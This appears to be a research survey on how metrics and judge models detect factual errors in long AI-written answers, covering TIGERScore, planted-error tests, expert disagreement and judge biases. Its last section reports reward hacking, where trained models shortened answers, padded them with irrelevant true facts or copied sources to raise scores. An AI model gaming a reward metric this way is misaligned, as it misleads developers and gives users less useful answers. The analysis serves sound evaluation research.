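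The researchers then judged samples of the annotations without knowing which model had made them. They accepted about 50% of the models' annotations and 45% of the workers'. The samples aren't fully comparable, because half of the models' annotations came from a different task, finding propaganda techniques in news articles. But neither the models nor the workers were reliable enough to serve as a standard without further checks.

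Even the models' correct annotations overlapped with the human ones on only 24% of characters when the error type had to match, and 51% when it didn't. Scoring the models by this overlap would have treated much of their correct work as wrong.

GPT-4o sometimes marked a passage as an error and then explained that the passage agreed with the data. A span test counts this as one false alarm, but a reader can easily dismiss it, unlike a confident but wrong explanation.

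Almaghout and colleagues found that the models did worst on minor errors. For major errors in the 2023 translations, people agreed with one another at an F1 of 0.45, and the models scored 0.31 to 0.43. For minor errors, agreement between people was 0.33, and the models scored only 0.12 to 0.17. If the same pattern holds for long answers, a metric may flag a false central claim but miss a smaller error, such as a wrong middle name.

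Models can also miss a serious problem that affects a whole text. In the 2025 data, about 60% of the translations into Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. Annotators were instructed to score such translations 0, and they did so with near-perfect consistency. The models received the same instruction but gave these translations high scores because the meaning was right, and their agreement with the annotators was worse than chance. Averaging the results across all languages would have hidden most of this failure.

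Marking spans is difficult partly for technical reasons. Almaghout and colleagues asked the models for the position of each error as well as its words, but at least 80% of the positions didn't match the words, so they had to search the text for the quoted words instead. A metric's result on a span test therefore depends partly on how well someone repairs its output. Without repair, the metric could look much worse at finding errors than it is.

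Human annotators also have trouble agreeing on omissions. When marking missing content in the 2025 translations, they agreed with one another at an F1 of only 0.20, and the models agreed with them at 0.07 to 0.15. Kasner and colleagues advise against relying on span marking for omissions and suggest combining it with another method.

These studies used models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are well behind the leading models of late 2026. Almaghout and colleagues also switched off or limited step-by-step reasoning in most of the models they used, while Kasner and colleagues found that models that reason before answering usually marked errors better. Current models may therefore have closed part of the gap, but better models don't make human annotators agree more with each other.

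All of these tasks provide a source, as the basketball reports did, so the results are probably better than an evidence-free metric would achieve on open questions.

### Reacting to planted errors

A test that uses planted errors doesn't need annotators to find them. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, used this idea to test whether metrics respond to increasing amounts of error. They took 100 questions that people had typed into Google, with correct answers drawn mostly from Wikipedia, and produced five versions of each answer:

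1. A language model paraphrased the correct answer.
2. A program picked out its facts, such as names, dates and quantities, and left out those already in the question.
3. A language model ranked the facts by importance, and the program divided the top ones into four groups, each with more and less important facts.
4. The model changed one group of facts at a time, so that each version kept the earlier errors and added new ones.

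A good metric should score the paraphrase highest and each later version lower, so a perfect tau between version number and score is −1. Six open judge models had tau values from −0.70 to −0.86. Methods that split the answer into claims and compared them with the correct answer did better, with values from −0.94 to −0.96. All of the methods use the correct answer, so this isn't a test of reference-free metrics. The experiments date from a 2025 workshop paper, and the 2026 version only expands the discussion of related work.

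The test may favour claim-by-claim methods, because each successive version of an answer has more changed facts and these methods score an answer by how many of its facts are right. A judge model that weights each error by how much it matters to the question could get a lower correlation without being a worse metric.

In one published example, the question is who the United States won its independence from. The first faulty version of the answer moves the adoption of the Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 5, 1776. The next two change further details, such as the year, but keep the statement that the colonies were no longer under British rule. Only the last version replaces "British" with "Spanish".

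Suppose a judge gives the paraphrase 5 points, each of the first three faulty versions 4 points because they still answer the question, and the last version 1 point. These scores are reasonable, but with three of them tied, the tie-corrected tau is −0.84, almost the same as the best judge model's in the study. Some of the judges' apparent weakness could therefore come from a sensible view of severity, although separating this from real mistakes would require looking at their scores for each answer.

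Planted errors can also be too easy to find. The first faulty version dates the event to August 5 but still calls the holiday "the Fourth of July", so a metric could detect the contradiction without any knowledge of history. Planted errors would test an evidence-free metric's knowledge only if they fit the rest of the answer. An example is changing "common" to "rare" in an answer that mentions uranium's abundance only once.

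Gharsallah and colleagues checked the quality of their errors by having two evaluators compare the automatically produced versions of 20 answers with a human expert's versions, without knowing which was which. The evaluators expressed no clear preference for most pairs, but their agreement was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.11. This suggests that the automatic versions were no worse than the expert's, but it doesn't show that each version is worse than the previous one by a similar amount.

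A result more relevant to reference-free metrics comes from FBI, a 2024 test set covered in the study's review of earlier work. FBI contains 2,400 altered answers in 22 categories, some with factual errors and others with different faults. On average, judge models missed the drop in quality more than half the time. They did better with a reference answer than when they scored an answer alone.

To test TIGERScore this way, a researcher could score a correct answer about nuclear weapons, a paraphrase of it, and a version with the false claim about uranium. Only the false version should lose points. Without the paraphrase, a metric that reacts to any change in wording would seem to have detected the error. Gharsallah and colleagues included one paraphrase per answer but no other harmless changes, such as added sentences without content, which can raise the scores of some automatic fact checkers.

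It would also matter who plants the errors. TIGERScore was trained partly on errors planted by GPT-4, so it might recognise the kinds of change that language models tend to make. In BUMP, an earlier set of 889 pairs of correct and faulty summaries, people wrote every error by hand because errors by models were systematically different. Handwritten errors would be a harder and more informative test for TIGERScore.

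## Where metric scores and expert judgements part

A metric and an expert may disagree about an answer because the metric is wrong, because experts themselves disagree, or because the metric measures a different quality from the one the expert judged. It helps to know the cause, since a stronger model may correct the metric's mistakes but can't make experts agree with one another or make a score measure something it wasn't designed for.

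### Missing content

TIGERScore passed about 41 of the 51 HaluQuestQA answers in which an expert had marked a gap, but part of this disagreement comes from definitions. For TIGERScore, an answer is incomplete if it leaves out a critical part of what the question asked for. The experts used the label more freely, and Sachdeva and colleagues describe five patterns in their marks:

| The expert's objection | Example |
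|---|---|
| The answer doesn't explain a key concept | An answer about video game graphics doesn't make "supersampling" clear |
| Part of the question goes unanswered | An answer about spam call centres only hints at why nobody has solved the problem |
| The text is unfinished or hard to follow | An answer about collisions denies any energy loss, then mentions a loss of kinetic energy |
| An example is missing | An answer about processor updates doesn't describe a single one |
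| A claim lacks support | An answer calls electric heaters 100% efficient without describing the mechanism |

Only the second pattern clearly fits TIGERScore's definition. The answer about heaters says they turn all the power they use into heat, which many readers would find sufficient, so a metric that passes it hasn't obviously failed. The paper doesn't report how common each pattern is, so we can't tell from the ten flagged answers how many critical gaps TIGERScore missed.

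### What happened when a model revised the answers

Revised versions of these answers provide a second check on the gaps. Sachdeva and colleagues had Llama 2 13B rewrite each answer using feedback from the detector they had trained to find incomplete sentences. They did the same with answers from ELI5 and from ASQA, the dataset of ambiguous questions. They scored all the answers with TIGERScore before and after revision, and three annotators compared the two versions for about 50 questions from each dataset.

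| Answers | Flagged by TIGERScore before | Flagged after | People found the revision more complete | People preferred the revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluQuestQA | 19.6% | 0.7% | 100% | 92% |
| ELI5 | 22.9% | 3.8% | 62% | 100% |
| ASQA | 34.8% | 16.6% | 18% | 60% |

The share of flagged answers fell by 18 or 19 percentage points on every dataset, but the improvement people saw varied widely between datasets. They judged the revision more complete in every HaluQuestQA comparison but in only 18% of ASQA comparisons, and called the other 82% ties. Their agreement on completeness was high, between 0.70 and 0.92.

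The ties show that the annotators didn't automatically judge a rewritten answer to be more complete. This makes it more likely that the original HaluQuestQA answers really did lack something that TIGERScore overlooked, even if the experts who marked the gaps were demanding.

TIGERScore could show little improvement because it had found no errors in about 80% of the original HaluQuestQA answers. Revising such an answer can't raise its score, however much the revision adds, so the share of flagged answers could fall by at most 19.6 points. Any metric that only subtracts points has this problem, since it gives all answers without detected errors the same score.

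The human verdicts also have limits. On ASQA, 60% of the preferences favoured the revision, but the annotators' agreement on preferences was only 0.02, practically chance, so there is no reliable human preference for a metric to match. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest that ambiguous questions have several correct answers, which makes it hard to choose between two of them. The annotators also did not separately judge whether the added material was true. Llama 2 13B had no search engine, so it could have filled a gap with something false.

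### Expert feedback against the detector's feedback

When Llama 2 13B revised the HaluQuestQA answers, the detector's apparent advantage over the experts' own feedback came down to 1 flagged result against 4. The paper's appendix repeats the comparison with two other models doing the rewriting. Converting all the percentages to counts gives this table, where each model's column is out of 153:

| Feedback given to the rewriting model | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Total |
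|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expert's | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| The detector's | 1 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| A general request for a more complete and accurate answer | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| None, only a request to improve the answer | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |

With Mistral 7B, the expert feedback did better, and the totals for the two kinds of feedback are the same. These results are therefore no evidence that the detector guides revisions better than the experts do. On ASQA and ELI5, which have many more answers, the detector's feedback led all three models to produce fewer flagged answers than the general request did, but those datasets had no expert feedback for comparison.

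In the last two rows, revisions passed TIGERScore about as often when the rewriting model received no information about the expert's objection as when it received all of it. The model may have found and filled the gaps by itself. But TIGERScore had missed most of the gaps in the originals, so it was a poor test of whether a revision had filled them. People might have noticed, but they compared only the detector-guided revisions with the originals. The experiment therefore can't show which source of feedback produces better answers.

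### Research reports and specialist readers

Specialists who read long reports disagree with metrics, and also with one another. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, examined ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark that scores AI-written reports on computer science questions. Its judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, assesses four qualities:

- answer recall, the share of points on a model-written checklist that the report covers
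- answer relevance, the share of paragraphs that address the question
- citation precision, the share of citations that support the claims they accompany
- citation recall, the share of claims that their citations fully support

The overall score is the average of the four. The citation scores measure whether a source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true, so a claim can pass even if its source is wrong.

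Five specialists, four of them with doctorates, ranked the reports in sets of three, spending 45 to 50 minutes on each set. Two specialists ranked each set, and they agreed with each other on 55.0% of the 600 resulting pairs of reports. The benchmark's overall score matched the specialists' verdicts on 51.6%. With three possible verdicts (either report is better, or they tie), random guessing would match about a third of the time.

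The specialists' basic agreement was 55.0%, but many of their disagreements were cases in which only one of them declared a tie. The paper says that giving half credit for these cases would raise agreement to 82.9%, which can't be right, because half credit for every disagreement would raise it only to 77.5%. The true effect of ties is therefore unclear, but the 55.0% figure probably makes the specialists look more divided than they were.

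By these figures, the benchmark seems almost as good as a second specialist. The pairs on which both specialists agreed are a harder test, because a mismatch there can't result from one specialist's unusual taste. The benchmark matched only 62.4% of these verdicts.

Some of those mismatches arise because the scores and the rankings measure different things. In two further rounds, the specialists both ranked the reports and rated each of the four qualities separately. The table pools the 135 pairs from these rounds:

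| Benchmark score | Matches the specialists' overall ranking | Matches their rating of the same quality |
|---|---|---|
| Answer recall | 25% | 59% |
| Answer relevance | 27% | 50% |
| Citation precision | 51% | 50% |
| Citation recall | 47% | 58% |
| Average of the four | 61% | 62% |

The answer recall score looks useless in the first column and reasonable in the second. It gives some indication of how much a report covers, but coverage alone didn't determine which report the specialists preferred. Hwang and colleagues conclude that overall preferences are suitable for comparing systems, but that testing a single score requires human ratings of the quality it measures. A study that compared TIGERScore's accuracy penalties with people's overall preferences would have the same problem.

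Metric scores and expert judgements can differ even when both rate the same quality, because they may cover different claims. For the citation scores, the specialists chose which claims to check, and these often weren't the ones the judge model had checked. When Hwang and colleagues had the specialists and the model assess the same claims, agreement rose to 75% for citation precision and 69% for citation recall. The model was usually more lenient than the specialists.

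The specialists also valued different things, so no single score can match all their rankings. One specialist's rankings followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage most closely, while another gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims.

Hwang and colleagues also report that the judge agrees better with people who know the general area than with people who know the exact topic, but the evidence is thin. The overall score matched the general-area group's ratings on 40 of 60 pairs and the exact-topic group's on 44 of 75, a difference that could easily be chance. The exact-topic group also wrote their own questions, and one of the systems differed between the groups.

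Agreement was better for averages over many reports, as it was for severity scores. The benchmark's ranking of the six systems had a tau of 0.40 with the specialists' ranking, compared with 0.25 for individual reports. Leaving out one system, Elicit, raised the tau for systems to 0.70. The specialists ranked Elicit's reports lower than the benchmark did, possibly because the researchers had reformatted them. But removing a system after seeing that it fits badly usually improves a correlation, so 0.40 is the safer figure.

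All this concerns the overall quality of reports. Specialists are less reliable judges of false claims than their qualifications suggest, since the specialists in *DeepFact* missed many planted errors when they worked alone.

### Finding the main point in a dense answer

A long answer can be fluent and stay on topic without answering the question. Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested in *LFQA-E* whether metrics detect this. They collected 7,323 pairs of long answers to English questions from ELI5 and to Chinese exam questions. For each pair, two annotators picked out the key points in a reference answer and decided which of the two answers covered them better, or whether they tied.

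One question is why drinking water doesn't make kidney stone pain worse. According to the reference, extra fluid produces more urine, which pushes the stone out. One respondent says that the extra fluid widens the passage and keeps the stone from getting stuck. The other insists that the pain does get worse and complains about medical staff who misunderstand it. Both replies are about kidney stones and pain, but the first is better because only it addresses what the extra fluid does.

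The 17 metrics in the test all received the reference, so none of them worked as a reference-free metric, and TIGERScore wasn't included. Their results should therefore be better than the same methods would achieve without one. The table shows how often some of them gave the same verdict as the annotators, averaged over the two languages:

| Method | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Three people with doctorates | 79.9% |
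| o1-mini, the best of the 17 metrics | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 57.5% |
| ROUGE | 52.6% |
| Judging by length alone | 47.7% |

Fan and colleagues examined the outputs of o1-mini and DeepSeek-V3 to find out why the models failed as judges. The two most common faults were misidentifying the key points and not penalising irrelevant or false information. Both are errors in the metric, since the reference contained what the judge model needed.

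The metrics also handled ties poorly. When people called two English answers equally good, GPT-4o agreed only 9% of the time, and no other judge model in that comparison did better. These models nearly always chose one answer as better. TIGERScore instead produces too many ties, giving so many answers a score of 0 that it often can't separate a good one from a bad one.

Judge models also disagreed with one another. On the English pairs, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B were each right a little over 60% of the time, but Cohen's kappa between their verdicts was only 0.055. Two judges with that accuracy and unrelated mistakes would have a kappa of about 0.06 if there were no ties. A vote among several such judges could therefore be more accurate than any one of them. Voting wouldn't work for every combination, because GPT-4o and o1-mini had a kappa of 0.43 and probably shared many mistakes.

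Part of the 19-point gap between people and the best metric may arise because the annotators compared each answer with a reference. A true and useful point that was missing from the reference got no credit, so a judge model that credited it would count as wrong. Experts had checked that the references covered all the key points, which reduces this problem, but a reference for an open question can rarely include every good point.

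Technical settings also mattered. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the English pairs fell from 59.6% to 2.7% under the setting that removes randomness from a model's choice of words. Random verdicts would score far higher, so DeepSeek-R1 had probably stopped producing usable verdicts. A user who saw only the final score might conclude that the model can't judge answers at all.

### Length, order and votes

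The choice between two answers can also depend on features largely unrelated to their content. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) collected 1.3 million human preferences between long answers and tested three judge models on a sample. The last column of the table covers sets of three answers in which a judge preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce such a cycle 25% of the time.

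| Judge model | Matched the human choice | Chose the longer answer, people the shorter | Chose the shorter answer, people the longer | Circular preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69% | 248 | 171 | 4.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68% | 248 | 184 | 15.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 68% | 232 | 199 | 12.2% |

The accuracy figures imply a test set of roughly 1,370 pairs, so GPT-4o chose the longer answer about 6 percentage points more often than people did. This suggests a modest bias towards length. But random mistakes would produce some of the difference if people usually preferred the shorter answer, and the paper doesn't report how often they did.

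Swapping the order of the two answers lowered the accuracy of Gemini and Llama by about 2 points and hardly changed GPT-4o's. The change in accuracy may understate the effect of order, because a swap that corrects 50 verdicts and makes 50 others wrong leaves accuracy the same. The share of verdicts that changed would be a better measure.

The human judgements in this comparison are also open to question. About 70% of the sample comes from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the reply with more votes counts as the preferred one. The voters weren't necessarily experts and weren't asked to check facts. For example, the Reddit reply about nuclear weapons got the most votes on its question despite its false claim about uranium.

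Jahan and colleagues also measured what these preferences depend on. They gave each answer nine scores, including one for factuality from VeriScore, and used a simple statistical model to predict the human choice from the differences in scores between answers. The model was right 68% of the time, about as often as the judge models. Coherence had a weight of 0.59, completeness 0.41 and factuality only 0.05.

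If those weights are roughly right, even a perfect detector of hallucinated errors would predict these preferences poorly, because the voters mostly ignored such errors or couldn't judge them. But the weights are only a rough guide. VeriScore's own mistakes would lower the weight of factuality, and the scores overlap so much that relevance ended up with a negative weight, as if people preferred irrelevant answers.

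### Does TIGERScore favour complex text?

Some evidence suggests that style also affects TIGERScore ratings. In *Free-text Rationale Generation under Readability Level Control*, Hsu, Feldhus and Hakimov (2024) had four models explain their own decisions on tasks such as checking medical claims. Each explanation was three sentences long and aimed at one of four reading levels, from sixth grade to college. On average, the more complex explanations received higher TIGERScore ratings.

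The pattern changed when Hsu and colleagues left out the explanations that scored 0, about half of the total. Explanations of medium complexity then often scored highest. Hsu and colleagues infer that simpler explanations contain more errors, but mostly minor ones. This may be true, because simplifying a medical claim can make it inaccurate, but TIGERScore may also wrongly flag plain language as missing detail. The study didn't have anyone check the reported errors, which would be necessary to decide between these possibilities.

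The study's human ratings can't settle the matter. Five annotators rated 200 explanations of decisions about hate speech, and their agreement was barely above chance, with an alpha of 0.04. Average coherence ratings for the reading levels ranged only from 2.94 to 3.03 on a four-point scale. The annotators identified the intended level just 24% of the time, about as often as by guessing among four options. Their slight preference for the middle levels means little if they couldn't tell the levels apart.

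In experiments by Sachdeva and colleagues, TIGERScore flagged 10% of the answers that Llama 2 7B wrote to general ELI5 questions, but 30% of those by Mistral 7B. TIGERScore is itself a version of Llama 2, so it may miss more errors in text that resembles its own. But Mistral's answers also did worse on a separate consistency check, so they may simply have contained more errors. That check used another Llama model as its judge, so it isn't fully independent evidence.

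### Do stronger judge models close the gap?

So far, newer general-purpose models have narrowed these gaps only a little. The table compares older and newer judges on three tests. The second test is the set of expert preferences that Xu and colleagues collected and Fan and colleagues used for comparison.

| Test | Older judge | Newer judges | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFQA-E | GPT-4o: 57.5% | GPT-5: 62.5% | 79.9% |
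| Preferences from Xu and colleagues | GPT-4o: 70.0% | GPT-5: 68.9% | Not given |
| ScholarQA-CS2, overall ranking | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 51.8% | GPT-5.1: 55.2%; Claude Sonnet 4.5: 57.1% | 55.0% |

On LFQA-E, GPT-5 closed about 5 points of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and people. On the second test, it did no better than GPT-4o, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-32B scored higher than both, at 74.2%. On the third, the newer judges already agree with the specialists about as well as the specialists agree with one another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 53.3% when it reasoned before answering, slightly worse than when it didn't.

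The differences between the tests make sense, because a judge that compares two answers with a reference has a definite task, and a better model should make fewer mistakes on it. Preferences depend partly on taste, and knowing more facts doesn't help a model guess whether a particular expert cares more about clarity or detail. The newer models in the table date from 2025, so current models may well do better on LFQA-E, but there is less reason to expect a large improvement on the other two tests.

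Training for the specific task may help more than general ability. Fan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to compare answers, which raised its accuracy on the English pairs from 60.6% to 68.6%. They trained it on the benchmark's own English questions, so the improvement might be smaller on new questions.

### Training models to score well

A developer can also train a model by rewarding it for answers that score well on a metric. Any flaw in the metric then becomes more serious, because the training favours answers that the metric overrates.

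Factual precision scores can differ from expert judgements because an answer can score well by making few claims. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on precision alone learned to write shorter and less detailed answers.

Rewarding detail as well as precision creates another loophole. In an early experiment, one model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about him. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was precise and detailed but said almost nothing about Wildes.

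The reward that Chen and colleagues settled on has three parts:

*r* = *S*/(*T* + 1) + *λ* log(1 + *S*) + *μJ*

*T* is the total number of claims and *S* the number supported. *J* is 1 if a judge model ranks the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights *λ* and *μ* control how much detail and general quality count.

Suppose one answer makes 5 claims, all supported, and another makes 30, of which 25 are supported. Plain precision is higher for the short answer, at 1.00 against 0.83. With a *λ* of 0.1, the first two parts of the reward are 0.83 + 0.18 = 1.01 for the short answer and 0.81 + 0.33 = 1.13 for the long one. The judge model's verdict can lower the relative score of an answer that is long and precise but off the subject.

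On six sets of questions, the trained model's factual precision rose by an average of 23.1 percentage points, and its answers contained 23% more supported claims. A judge model also preferred its answers to the original model's more than half the time. However, these results come from automatic scores. The training used a fast version of VeriScore and the final test used the original, which reduces the risk that the gains only reflect errors specific to the fast version. The test can't rule out gains from flaws that both versions share, such as giving credit for true but irrelevant claims.

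Amatya and colleagues examined that flaw when they tried to reproduce the method. The reward rose with the number of supported but irrelevant claims in an answer, so padding could raise it. But only 36% of the biographies by the model trained on this reward contained such claims. That was the lowest share among the models that wrote long answers; the highest was 46%. There is therefore no sign that this model had learned to pad its answers. However, its training run was only a tenth as long as the original, and a longer one might have given a different result.

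Another method in the same study, FAITH, clearly went wrong, although its factual precision on biographies alone would have suggested success. Its reward suited short quiz answers, and the trained model's biographies shrank to about one sentence, with an average of 0.4 supported claims. Yet they had the highest factual precision of all the models, at 0.37 compared with 0.35 for the untrained model. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the trained model's accuracy fell from 42% to 17%.

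When an answer has source texts, a model can also score well by copying them. *Copying Is Not Grounding*, a 2026 paper on this problem, cites earlier evidence from AI search engines that more precise citations came with more copying and that users found such answers less useful. The metric correctly rates the copied sentences as faithful to the source, but it doesn't measure whether they help the reader.

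The same would probably happen to a model trained to improve its TIGERScore. Each reported error lowers the score and nothing raises it, so a short answer with few claims would be safest. The penalty for missing content should discourage this, but TIGERScore fails to detect many omissions. Training would also leave in place any false claim that TIGERScore doesn't flag, and could remove true statements that it wrongly penalises.
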